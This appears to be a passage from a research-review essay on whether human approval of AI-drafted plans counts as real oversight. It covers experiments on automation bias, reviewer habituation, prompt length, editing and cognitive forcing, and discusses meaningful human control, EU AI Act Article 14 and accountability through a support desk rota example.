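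The testers weren't working on their own projects, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. The decline over the session looks like fatigue or habit, but it could partly be because people who click quickly saw more of the late prompts. Even so, the early figure is very low for a command that was meant to be obviously dangerous. The test didn't put the command in a plan, so it can't show whether people would have caught it there.

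People may also approve AI agents' work more readily after months of reviewing it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews from a seven-month period in 2025. The 400 people in the study had each reviewed at least 10 code changes that AI agents submitted to public software projects. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last tenth.

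In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general. The agents' changes didn't get smaller, so a drop in size doesn't explain the rise in their approval. That rise also followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than it followed the date.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more, they were overloaded, or approving had become a habit. They lean towards habit, because reviewers with justified trust should approve more without inspecting less. However, the number of comments depends on how many faults reviewers find as well as how hard they look, so reviewers who read just as carefully but find fewer faults will comment less and approve more often.

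The companies updated their agents during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of the code's quality. The rise with experience suggests that better agents are not the whole explanation, but teams may also have learned which jobs to give an agent. It is unclear whether any of this applies to plans, because the work under review was finished code.

### Why plans may get more scrutiny than single actions

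The gap between 39% and 3% could arise even if people scrutinize each step of a plan no more carefully than a permission prompt, because a plan contains many steps and an objection to any one of them can be enough to reject it. If a user objects to 3% of steps, the same share as for single actions, and each objection is independent of the others, the chance of rejecting a plan with *n* steps is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is 26% for 10 steps and 39% for 16. This calculation is a simplification, since real objections aren't independent and people also reject plans for what is missing.

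People also choose when to ask for a plan. The practitioners Felder studied often skipped planning for small changes, so people tend to ask for plans on the tasks where an agent is most likely to make a mistake. Permission prompts also appear during routine work, and Anthropic accepts that most of them are probably for safe commands. Sensible users would approve those commands, which partly explains a low rejection rate for the prompts.

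There is still good reason to think that plans get more attention than permission prompts, partly because they are rarer. A developer may see one plan for a task, while Anthropic says that permission prompts require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. But frequent prompts can also weaken scrutiny of plans. One of Felder's practitioners had answered so many requests for confirmation that saying yes became a reflex, and they stopped talking the plan through with the agent.

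A plan also gives the reader more to judge by. She can compare the whole proposal with what she wanted, whereas a single action may mean little by itself. Deleting a folder could be harmless tidying, or it could destroy the only copy of the files. If the support desk's AI asked for permission to book one temp for one Monday, the manager would have little reason to refuse. If it showed her a month's rota, she could at least see that the temps would be answering phones on their first day at the company.

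Users also gain more from rejecting a plan than from refusing an action. Rejecting a plan gets them a better one before the agent has done any work, while refusing an action interrupts a job already under way. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed preferred to settle the design early because changing code later was more trouble. They also found it hard to get an agent back on track once it had gone wrong. One said that correcting it midway didn't work, and that they had to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again.

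But even a perfect review of a plan would miss mistakes that arise only when the agent acts. In He and colleagues' trial, the plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the assistant then chose the wrong itinerary. Even when people could correct the assistant's actions, only about 23% got the right trip, compared with at most 6% when they couldn't.

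## Whether drafting first, editing or longer instructions help

The support desk manager could do some of the thinking herself before she asks the AI for a rota, while she writes the instruction, or after the draft arrives. Researchers have tested remedies at each of these points. Most measured how people felt about the result or how well they caught mistakes, but hardly any measured both.

### Deciding before the AI does

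One simple remedy is to make people settle on an answer before they see the AI's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 findings. Eleven saw an AI's estimates alongside the X-rays. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the estimates and could change them.

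Radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who decided before seeing them. Nearly all of the difference came from non-urgent findings. For critical findings the figures were 67% and 65%, perhaps because the radiologists took more care when the animal's life was at risk.

Deciding first made the radiologists follow the AI less often, but it didn't clearly make them better at knowing when to follow it. On findings that experts usually agree about, those who decided first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were right slightly less often, 94% compared with 96%. With so few radiologists, these gaps could be due to chance. The AI was also more accurate than the radiologists overall, so ignoring it led to some mistakes.

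The radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 decisions, or about 5% of the decisions on which they and the AI had disagreed. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Deciding first may therefore keep people from anchoring on the AI's answer but lead them to anchor on their own. If the manager had decided on two temps before seeing a draft, she might have stuck to two even if the draft included a good reason for three.

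This independence didn't add any detectable time. Both groups averaged about three minutes per image, although some radiologists worked much faster than others.

### Drafting before asking for help

A plan takes more work than a yes-or-no diagnosis, so experiments on writing are a closer match. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to argue for a health claim, such as that urine doesn't soothe a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half had to write three ideas of their own before using it.

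Participants who wrote first felt more ownership of the result (4.99 out of 7 compared with 3.97, *d* ≈ 0.84), and their ideas shared less wording with the AI's. They also listed more ideas on average, 5.6 compared with 3.9, but this difference wasn't quite statistically significant. The rules may partly explain it, since anyone who already had three ideas before opening the chatbot would naturally end up with more than three. Those who wrote first took nearly 12 minutes in total, about two minutes longer. Qin and colleagues told everyone not to worry about whether their ideas were factual, so the experiment provides little evidence about quality.

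Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes a larger experiment with about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management. Some did a writing task by hand, some copied and pasted an AI's answer, and some collaborated with the AI. Compared with writing by hand, copying lowered people's sense of ownership by nearly 20%, while collaborating left it about the same.

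The collaborators wrote the first draft themselves and then used the AI to refine it, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*. The experiment therefore supports drafting first, but it can't show whether managers who edit an AI's draft get the same benefit.

It also shows why people may not bother to draft first. Those who copied enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the result, by up to 29%. Everyone then did a second task by hand, and those who had copied on the first were 21% less satisfied with their work than those who had written both by hand. In another experiment, reported in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), 166 of the 200 people with access to an AI used it to help produce at least a first draft.

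The best evidence on quality and memory comes from *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026). Its 393 participants each played a city councillor deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water pollution case. They had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and write an essay defending their decision. A chatbot that had all the documents was available for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

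The essay score was the number of valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about the documents' trustworthiness, minus the number of errors. One-sidedness was the difference between the number of arguments for the offer and the number against it.

| When the chatbot was available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled out of 7, 30 minutes | One-sidedness, 30 minutes |
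|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 | 3.79 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 | 3.34 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 | 3.42 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 | 4.41 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes did better if they got it late. This reversal was statistically significant, but the pairwise differences in essay score among the 30-minute groups were not. Drafting first may be bad advice for someone in a hurry. In the 10-minute group that got the chatbot late, 38% said they couldn't use it effectively.

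When they had plenty of time, people who got the chatbot late scored no higher than people who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided and had just as many arguments. Eight of them had argued only against the offer before getting the chatbot, and afterwards they added an average of about two arguments for the offer. Using AI after the first draft can supply some of the criticism that authors tend not to give their own work.

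The benefit for understanding is less clear. People who had the chatbot throughout recalled about one document fewer than people who never had it. Those who got it late fell in between, and their recall wasn't significantly better than that of people who got it early. The early and late groups also scored almost the same on a test of facts from the documents. People's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed either, so they probably wouldn't have noticed whether the timing helped or harmed them.

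Drafting first may have some lasting benefit. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) reviews a creative problem-solving experiment in which free use of ChatGPT improved people's work only while they had it. People who had to think before using ChatGPT did best on a later task without AI. The review also covers the small fourth session of Kosmyna and colleagues' essay study, in which people who had started without AI seemed to remember more than those who had started with it.

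None of these experiments involved a plan with a missing step, so it is still a guess that listing the requirements first would help the manager notice one. Spending ten minutes on what January's rota has to allow for seems sensible, because she might well think of training and could then compare the AI's draft with her list.

### Writing longer instructions

People who don't want to write a draft could put more work into the prompt instead. In Joshi and Vogel's short-story experiment, described earlier, people felt more ownership when they had to write longer prompts. The trade-off is that longer prompts take more time to write.

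| What people wrote | Ownership, out of 7 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt of at least 3 words | 1.80 | 5.3 minutes |
| A prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 | 3.9 minutes |
| A prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 | 8.4 minutes |
| The whole story | 6.29 | 9.5 minutes |

The 50-word minimum for prompts seems to be the best compromise between ownership and time. It recovered nearly half of the ownership lost with three-word prompts and took about 40% as long as writing the whole story. The longest prompts recovered a little more ownership but saved only about a minute. In a second experiment, with 34 people, Joshi and Vogel raised the minimum to 175 and then 200 words, and ownership didn't rise further.

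Most of the longer prompts included parts of the story as well as instructions to the AI. One participant wrote about a girl who keeps asking her grandmother for a dog and gets one for Christmas. The finished stories were therefore closer to what people had in mind. A longer instruction could help the manager in the same way, and writing it might also remind the manager of the training week. But leaving a fact out of a story like this doesn't cause trouble later, so these experiments can't show whether people who write longer instructions get plans with fewer gaps.

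Few users would accept a minimum prompt length outside an experiment, so Joshi and Vogel tried a submit button that people had to hold down for longer if their prompt was short. In a trial with 156 people, those who had to hold it for up to 20 seconds wrote an average of 77 words, compared with 35 with a normal button. Raising the maximum to 60 seconds made no further difference.

A follow-up, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, tested whether such obstacles also increase ownership. It compared a normal prompt box with the 60-second button and with a slider that people had to drag up and down up to 225 times if they wrote very little. The median prompt grew from 15 words to 35 with the button and 49 with the slider. Median ownership rose from 28 out of 100 to 41 with the button and 47.5 with the slider.

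Despite these gains, ownership stayed below the middle of the scale even with the slider, and people found both obstacles more frustrating than the normal box. All 29 participants used the normal box first, so some of the rise in ownership may have come from getting used to the task.

Longer prompts don't seem to explain all of the gain. In another experiment, with 30 new people, an AI suggested details to add whenever someone stopped typing. Median prompt lengths then exceeded 150 words with both obstacles, but ownership wasn't significantly higher than in the first experiment. Joshi and Vogel found that reported mental effort predicted ownership better than prompt length did. One participant said the slider created "a slightly deeper connection" to the story because using it felt like work.

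Dragging a slider contributes nothing to a story, so if this participant's reaction is common, designers could make a plan feel more like the user's own by adding a task that doesn't improve it. The people who retyped AI-written goals in Chi and colleagues' trial still felt little ownership of them, which is some reason to doubt this. Useful questions don't necessarily increase attachment either, since the chatbots that questioned people until their goals were specific did not make them more committed.

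### Editing a finished draft

Most people who use an AI-drafted plan do their work after the draft arrives. Draxler and colleagues studied this with postcards, which people either wrote themselves or signed after choosing or editing an AI-written text. As Joshi and Vogel describe it, people felt little ownership of the AI's text but still didn't list the AI as an author, which Draxler and colleagues call the AI ghostwriter effect. So signing a text is poor evidence that someone feels it is theirs. In the same study, people felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text.

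A study of 1,923 workers in the United States and Canada also links editing with ownership. Participants used AI for tasks such as planning a salary negotiation. Those who accepted its answers with little or no change reported weaker ownership of their ideas and less confidence in their own reasoning, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Letting AI Do Your Work Erodes Your Confidence*. The study is correlational, as Asianet Newsable notes, and people who trust their own judgement may edit more as a result. The study also grouped editing with questioning and rejecting answers, which take much more thought than changing a few words.

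Students in *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* similarly felt that AI-assisted work was still theirs when they had set its goals, judged and revised the AI's output, and could explain the result. By that standard, the manager's two edits would do little to make the rota hers, since she couldn't explain why it has three temps.

People can be more willing to accept a machine's work if they are allowed to make small changes to it. In experiments published in 2018 by Dietvorst and colleagues, people made forecasts, such as how well students would do on a test, and chose whether to rely on an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose it if they could adjust its forecasts, even if they could adjust them only very slightly. More freedom to adjust made little difference.

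Participants in those experiments benefited because the algorithm forecast better than they did. If the algorithm had been bad, being able to make the same small adjustments might still have persuaded them to rely on it. An "edit" button could likewise lead people to approve a plan whether or not it deserves approval. But Dietvorst and colleagues studied forecasts, which people can adjust by a point or two, whereas fixing a plan may require adding a missing step.

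### Making people stop and think

Some designers have tried to improve scrutiny with cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that people must complete before they can go on. The steps are meant to stop people from relying on a quick impression. Checklists in aviation and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine are older examples. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested several versions in which people had to ask for AI advice, wait for it, or make their own decision before seeing it.

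With these steps, people were less likely to follow bad advice than when they saw only the AI's recommendation and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best. Fogliato and colleagues add that cognitive forcing has generally taken extra time. A company that sells an AI planner therefore has a reason to leave these steps out.

In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students on a data science course wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 then made eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had designed four of the suggestions to be flawed. For example, one cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. About half of the 129 students in the main comparison just accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the rest also had to write a reason each time.

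| | Accepted sound suggestions | Accepted flawed suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject only | 81% | 65% |
| Accept or reject with a written reason | 86% | 41% |

The students who gave reasons rejected more bad suggestions without rejecting more good ones. This is closer to calibrated trust than what the radiologists achieved by deciding first. But among students who didn't accept every suggestion, those who gave reasons took longer, a median of about five minutes compared with two for the others.

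Many students gave reasons with little substance. They defended flawed suggestions with remarks such as "worth adding", and some rejected all four with the same few words. Having to write even a brief reason may have slowed them down enough to notice some problems. If so, the benefit could fade once people learn to type "fine" in every box, and a single classroom exercise wouldn't show that.

The results also count against relying on drafting first. All of these students had their own proposal before they saw the suggestions, although almost half had used AI to prepare it. When they did not have to give reasons, they still accepted nearly two thirds of the flawed suggestions. People may know their own draft well and still judge an AI's suggested additions poorly.

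Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on AI-drafted plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews, for which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered what would happen if one of the plan's steps changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

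Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, without increasing mental effort. Adding the "what if" questions brought no further benefit and may have made things worse, yet participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. As with Balepur and colleagues' plans for answering quiz questions, people's preferences poorly predicted what helped them.

The right question about assumptions, such as "Does this rota assume that temps can take calls on their first day?", would show the manager the problem at once. But an AI that doesn't know about the training is unlikely to ask it, so a general question about what new staff need may help her more.

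### Writing the plan together

Another approach is to let people keep revising the draft as they work. Feng and colleagues built Cocoa, a system in which a researcher and an AI agent write a plan together in a shared document. The researcher can change steps, assign each one to themselves or the agent, and revise the rest of the plan as results come in. In a laboratory study with 16 researchers and a field trial with seven, participants found the agent easier to steer than a chat assistant and no harder to use.

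According to Pierce and colleagues' theory, more control should increase ownership. But people who can direct an agent may not know what to change. Developers using Waypoint made more requests, though it wasn't clear that they understood the plans better. Neither greater ownership nor the ability to direct an agent shows whether people would notice a bad step.

### What the trials leave blank

A dash in the table below means that none of the trials described here provides a result. The times come from very different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of how long each approach takes.

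| Remedy | Tested by | Ownership | Understanding | Flaws found | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Fogliato and colleagues | — | — | No clear gain | None detected |
| Drafting first | Qin and colleagues; Zhi and colleagues | Higher | No clear gain | — | About 2 minutes for a list of ideas |
| Writing a longer instruction | Joshi and Vogel | Higher, up to about 150 words | — | — | About 3 minutes for 150 words instead of three |
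| Making short instructions tedious to send | Joshi and Vogel | Higher | — | — | Up to a minute of holding a button |
| Editing the draft | Draxler and colleagues; He and colleagues | Higher with more influence | — | No clear gain | — |
| Making slight adjustments | Dietvorst and colleagues | — | — | — | — |
| Giving a reason for each decision | Tao and colleagues | — | — | More | About 3 minutes for eight suggestions |
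| Answering questions about assumptions | Ghosh and colleagues | — | — | More | — |
| Planning jointly in Cocoa | Feng and colleagues | — | — | — | — |
| Reviewing a plan in Waypoint | Felder and colleagues | — | No clear gain | — | About 10 minutes |

Among the remedies that clearly increased ownership, only editing also has a result on whether people reject flawed work, and its two results come from different experiments. The remedies that clearly helped people reject flawed work have no result on ownership.

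So small edits may restore people's feeling of ownership even if they check nothing. People can feel more ownership after work unrelated to finding mistakes, such as writing a longer prompt or perhaps even dragging a slider. People who edit can also leave serious errors in, as some doctors in Biro's study did when they changed flawed replies.

The manager's two edits were of this kind. A personal change like moving a colleague off the late shift could make the manager feel the rota was hers. If it also made her feel she had reviewed the plan, she may have been less likely to ask about the temps.

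The evidence for this is still indirect. Nobody seems to have asked people to make a trivial change to an AI-drafted plan, then measured both their sense of ownership and how many planted flaws they found. Two small edits may also be too few to create much ownership. In the experiments where ownership clearly rose, people wrote several ideas or at least a few dozen words.

An edit can also come from real scrutiny. If she had changed the rota so that the temps trained for a week before taking calls, that one edit would have been worth more than a dozen changes to shifts. An edit matters if making it required her to test the plan against something she knew, and a remedy that only increases the number of edits gives her no particular reason to do that.

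## What approval must include to count as oversight

The manager approved the January rota by signing it, and her two edits show that she at least opened it, but neither shows that she oversaw the AI's work. Human oversight means that a person has the ability and the duty to understand, check and stop what an AI system does. Lawmakers are relying on it to make AI safer in areas such as hiring and medicine, so it matters whether approving a plan counts as oversight.

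Overseeing an AI-drafted plan takes understanding, scrutiny and a commitment to checking, but not a commitment to the plan itself. A bridge inspector, for example, has to understand how bridges carry weight and examine the one in front of her closely. She also has to be committed to inspecting, or her expertise won't help much. She doesn't need to like the bridge, and most people would want a different inspector if she had designed it. Two philosophical accounts help specify how much understanding, scrutiny and commitment an overseer needs.

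### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human involvement. Many governments wanted people to keep such control, but policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that a person's presence isn't enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has very little control.

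Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take two conditions for personal responsibility from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza and extend them to people and machines acting together. First, a responsible person decides in a way that responds to reasons, so she would act differently if she had a strong reason to. Second, the way of deciding must be her own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, for example, can't blame the coin, because she chose to rely on it.

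They call their first condition "tracking". The whole arrangement of people and machines must respond to the relevant facts and human reasons, and behave differently if those were different. They give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photos. It gave good results, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

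A plan can fail in the same way. The AI would have written the same rota whether temps needed a week of training or none, so on this point the rota doesn't respond to the facts. That would still be true if the agency happened to send temps who had worked at the desk before and January went well. But the condition also applies to the manager. If she would have noticed the missing week and added it, her scrutiny makes the approved plan respond to the facts even though the draft didn't.

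The other condition, "tracing", concerns people. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail when these two kinds of understanding are split between people. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Similarly, a planning tool's engineers may know that it can't allow for facts nobody has given it, but think that checking is the customer's job. The manager knows that she is accountable for the phones, but assumes that such a complete rota covers the essentials.

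People can also be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but she is responsible for it because she chose to drink before driving. Similarly, if the manager had left the rota until five minutes before the deadline, lack of time wouldn't excuse a poor review. Designers have duties too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who should check before take-off that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do, and argue that designers mustn't make such checks unduly difficult. By that standard, a company whose planning tool hides its assumptions shares the blame when a user misses one.

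This account requires less than it may seem to. A commander who knows that a weapon can't obey the laws of war, and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack, is in control of it. So is a manager who puts untrained temps on the phones to save money. Control makes them culpable without making their plans good. The words "in a position to understand" may also cover people who skim. The manager could have understood the rota by reading it properly, so she may satisfy the tracing condition without having checked anything.

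### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to reduce it.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How the manager could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A real way to change the outcome | Her director will use the rota whatever she says |
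| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of what would reduce it | She doesn't realise that the rota ignores training |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | She is exhausted and can't keep her mind on it |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk | She only wants the rota off her desk |

On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. If she also has fitting intentions, she is an effective overseer. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much of each condition a person needs depends on the stakes. They also warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that isn't connected to anything. An approval screen is a pseudo-option if the agent has already booked the temps and can't cancel the booking.

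The manager knew that temps need training, but it didn't occur to her while she was reading the plan. If this means she lacked epistemic access, then by definition she wasn't morally responsible for preventing the problem, and her inattention excuses her. Sterz and colleagues could reply that she did have access, because the fact was in her memory. But then she may have met all four conditions and still approved a bad plan, so it would be odd to call her "effective". Tracing offers a better answer, because even if she lacked the knowledge when she signed, she was responsible for how carefully she chose to read.

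Commitment matters for having fitting intentions, which can conflict with the rest of a person's job. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who has to find the strongest candidates and also prevent unfairness by the AI that ranks them. The support desk manager needs a finished rota by tonight but is also supposed to look for reasons to reject it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study based on design workshops, proposes a partial remedy of making oversight work motivating and satisfying, so that people are more likely to want to do it well.

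Someone who expects to justify an approval may read more carefully. But Sterz and colleagues point out that people who have to file a report only when they overrule the AI may not overrule it even when they have doubts. A company could avoid this by asking for a reason either way, as the researchers did with the students who judged AI suggestions for their research proposals.

Approval is only one part of overseeing an AI agent. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues set limits before giving an agent a task, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. If a plan puts temps on the phones, for example, a weak review matters less when someone is watching on the first Monday and can take them off, and more when nobody meant to check again after approving it.

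### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The oversight measures should suit the system's risks and level of autonomy.

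Article 14(4)(b) names automation bias and requires providers to help overseers stay aware of it, particularly when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on. An AI-drafted plan fits that description fairly well. But someone can be aware of the bias and still have it. In the experiment on AI-written research abstracts, telling people that an AI had written the text hardly affected how much they edited it.

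These rules don't apply yet. An amending law signed on 8 July 2026, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, publishes in full, set new dates for high-risk systems:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices

A system already on the market by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The amendments didn't change the wording of Article 14.

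The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists a lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. By then, the European standards bodies had published only the quality management standard for high-risk AI and were still working on the others. Companies therefore do not yet have an official standard for checking whether their overseers can resist automation bias.

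The manager's rota would probably fall outside Article 14 even after 2027. Annex III covers AI that allocates work according to people's behaviour or personal traits, but an ordinary rota is built from opening hours and headcount. Many AI-drafted plans will fall outside Article 14 for similar reasons, so their users will have to decide for themselves what a proper review involves.

Sterz and colleagues find Article 14 uneven because it singles out automation bias but doesn't mention exhaustion or the many other things that impair judgement. It also requires that overseers can interpret a system's output but doesn't mention its input, which was the problem in the manager's case. She could interpret every line of the rota correctly and still not think to ask what she had failed to tell the AI.

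### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Ben Green, a US scholar of technology policy, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse. He compared 41 policy documents that called for such oversight with evidence about what people can do, and concluded that people are often unable to do what the policies require. Such a rule then makes a flawed system look acceptable, because officials can point to the person who checks it. When something goes wrong, they can blame that person instead of the decision to use the system.

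A company could do the same with AI-drafted rotas. It might truthfully tell its staff that a manager approves every rota, even though she has ten minutes for each and no list of constraints to check it against. If a rota leaves the phones unanswered, the company can discipline her and keep using the software. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute in Germany, describes the same false comfort in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, saying that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

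Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed but think critics go too far if they dismiss oversight altogether. They cite a 2020 study in which De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff who screened child welfare calls were less likely to follow an algorithm's risk score when it was wrong. Training can improve oversight, especially if it exposes people to the system's mistakes. It can also help if the system gives one answer when it is confident and otherwise offers a short list that very probably contains the right one. People choosing from such lists made better decisions on some tasks. This approach would be hard to use for a staffing plan, since nobody can guarantee that one of three rotas is sound.

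These replies are consistent with much of Green's argument. He wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do it, and successful cases are the evidence he asks for. The disagreement is over who has the burden of proof. If a law assumes that oversight works until someone shows otherwise, the false reassurance can last for years. Providing the proof wouldn't be hard for AI-drafted plans. A company could slip twenty flawed rotas into a trial, some of them with missing steps, see how many its managers catch, and use the results to decide whether their approval should count as a safeguard.

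Even if managers did badly in that trial, the approval rule still benefits employees and customers by giving them a named person to complain to. That is a reason to have a contact person, but the company shouldn't count her as protection against bad plans.

### Feeling responsible and being answerable

Using AI can also make people feel less responsible for what they produce. Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026), in *Delegated Minds*, had 138 people do a writing task either by hand or with an assistant based on a GPT model. People who used the assistant felt that they had less control over the text, had put less of themselves into it and knew it less well, and that it matched who they were less closely. These feelings went with lower psychological ownership, which explained the whole drop in how responsible they felt.

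The first three losses match the routes to ownership that Pierce and colleagues proposed decades earlier, so the result fits their theory well. But the data don't easily support the claim that ownership "explained the whole drop." If the two groups were equal in size, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about *d* = 0.5 or larger, so it could have missed a moderate effect of AI that didn't pass through ownership. People who feel a text is theirs will also tend to say they are responsible for it, because the two statements mean similar things. The task was writing, so the experiment can't show how people feel about a plan that others must live with.

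Having a real choice may also matter. In an experiment on human oversight in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker connection between their own actions and a drone crash. A manager who receives a single finished January rota an hour before the deadline may likewise feel less knowledgeable about it and less connected to its results.

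But feeling responsible is different from being answerable. People are answerable when others can demand an explanation from them and impose consequences. The manager is answerable for the rota because she signed it and it is her job, and she would be even if she had forgotten about it. A new temp who spends the first Monday apologising to callers may feel terrible about the queue, but nobody will ask her to account for it. Low ownership can weaken the feeling of responsibility without removing the duty to answer for the work. The postcard study found that people can sign a text as its sole author without feeling that it is theirs.

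Oversight requires that whoever approves a plan be accountable for it and able to explain the decision. If the regional director asks why untrained people were on the phones, the manager who approved the plan should be able to say what assumptions it relied on, how she checked them and why she accepted the risk. Saying that the AI wrote it explains only where the plan came from.

The feeling is still useful, because it gives people a reason to read carefully. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that control can fail if commanders don't see themselves as responsible for a machine's actions. But making users feel more ownership of AI-drafted plans could backfire, since people may be less critical of a plan they feel is their own. It would be safer for the manager to feel that the decision is hers but the draft is someone else's. A newspaper editor, for example, can take full responsibility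 for what the paper prints and still cut a reporter's favourite paragraph.

On this view, an approval counts as oversight only if the approver could really have refused the plan, can say what it assumes, has checked the riskiest assumptions against something other than the draft, and knows that she will be the one explaining the plan. The manager could refuse her rota and knew that she was responsible for it. She had checked one colleague's evening class and a public holiday, but these were not the riskiest assumptions.

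### How AI differs from a staff of human drafters

Ministers and chief executives have long signed plans that other people wrote. A health minister doesn't calculate how many nurses a province will need in 2035, and may read only the summary. If that counts as responsible government, it seems unfair to demand more of a manager who signs an AI-drafted rota.

The minister's signature matters largely because of the people who worked on the plan. An official drafted it, a finance team costed it, lawyers read it, and each of them would be in trouble for missing something obvious. The pilot in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics in the same way. He can't examine every part of the aircraft, and if a mechanic has skipped an inspection, the mechanic may be responsible. If an AI replaces the official who writes the first draft and everyone else does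 the same work as before, the minister loses little. The manager has no finance team or lawyers, so the whole process consists of her and the AI.

**Accountability.** An official who forgets the training week may lose a promotion, so she has a personal reason to get the plan right. An AI system has no career at stake, and the company that sells it is unlikely to compensate anyone for leaving out a fact the customer never mentioned. But careers also give officials reasons to hide bad news or protect their own budgets. An AI has no department budget to protect, though it may be too ready to agree with whoever is asking.

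**Approval must include the chance to question the drafter.** A minister can ask an official what worries her about the plan, and she may bring up something she left out of the document. Good staff will raise it without being asked. The manager can also question an AI, at any hour and as often as she likes, without causing offence, and it will offer alternatives. But its explanation of a step may be a plausible reason produced on the spot that has little to do with how the step got into the draft. The choice-blindness experiments showed that people do this too. The bigger difference is that a colleague who has worked at the desk knows about the training, while an AI given one paragraph of instructions doesn't. That gap will shrink where companies give AI systems access to their records, but some constraints aren't written down.

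People write plans slowly, which limits how many anyone has to review. Suppose a director has six hours a week to read plans and her staff write 12, so she can spend half an hour on each. If AI lets the same staff submit 120, she has three minutes for each. Her review can become worthless even if the plans are as good as before. She could limit how many plans she accepts each week, but that would give up some of the speed that made the AI attractive.

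People who plan separately tend to forget different things, but people who use the same AI can all miss the same thing. Suppose a company has 200 support desks, and each manager who writes her own rota has a 10% chance of forgetting the training week. If the managers make mistakes independently, about 20 desks will have untrained temps in January, and the other 180 can take some of their calls. If all 200 instead use the same AI with the same template, which has a 10% chance of leaving training out, the average is still 20 desks. But there is now a 10% chance that every desk will have untrained temps at once, with no other desk free to help. A shared mistake is easier to fix once someone notices it, because one correction to the template fixes it everywhere.

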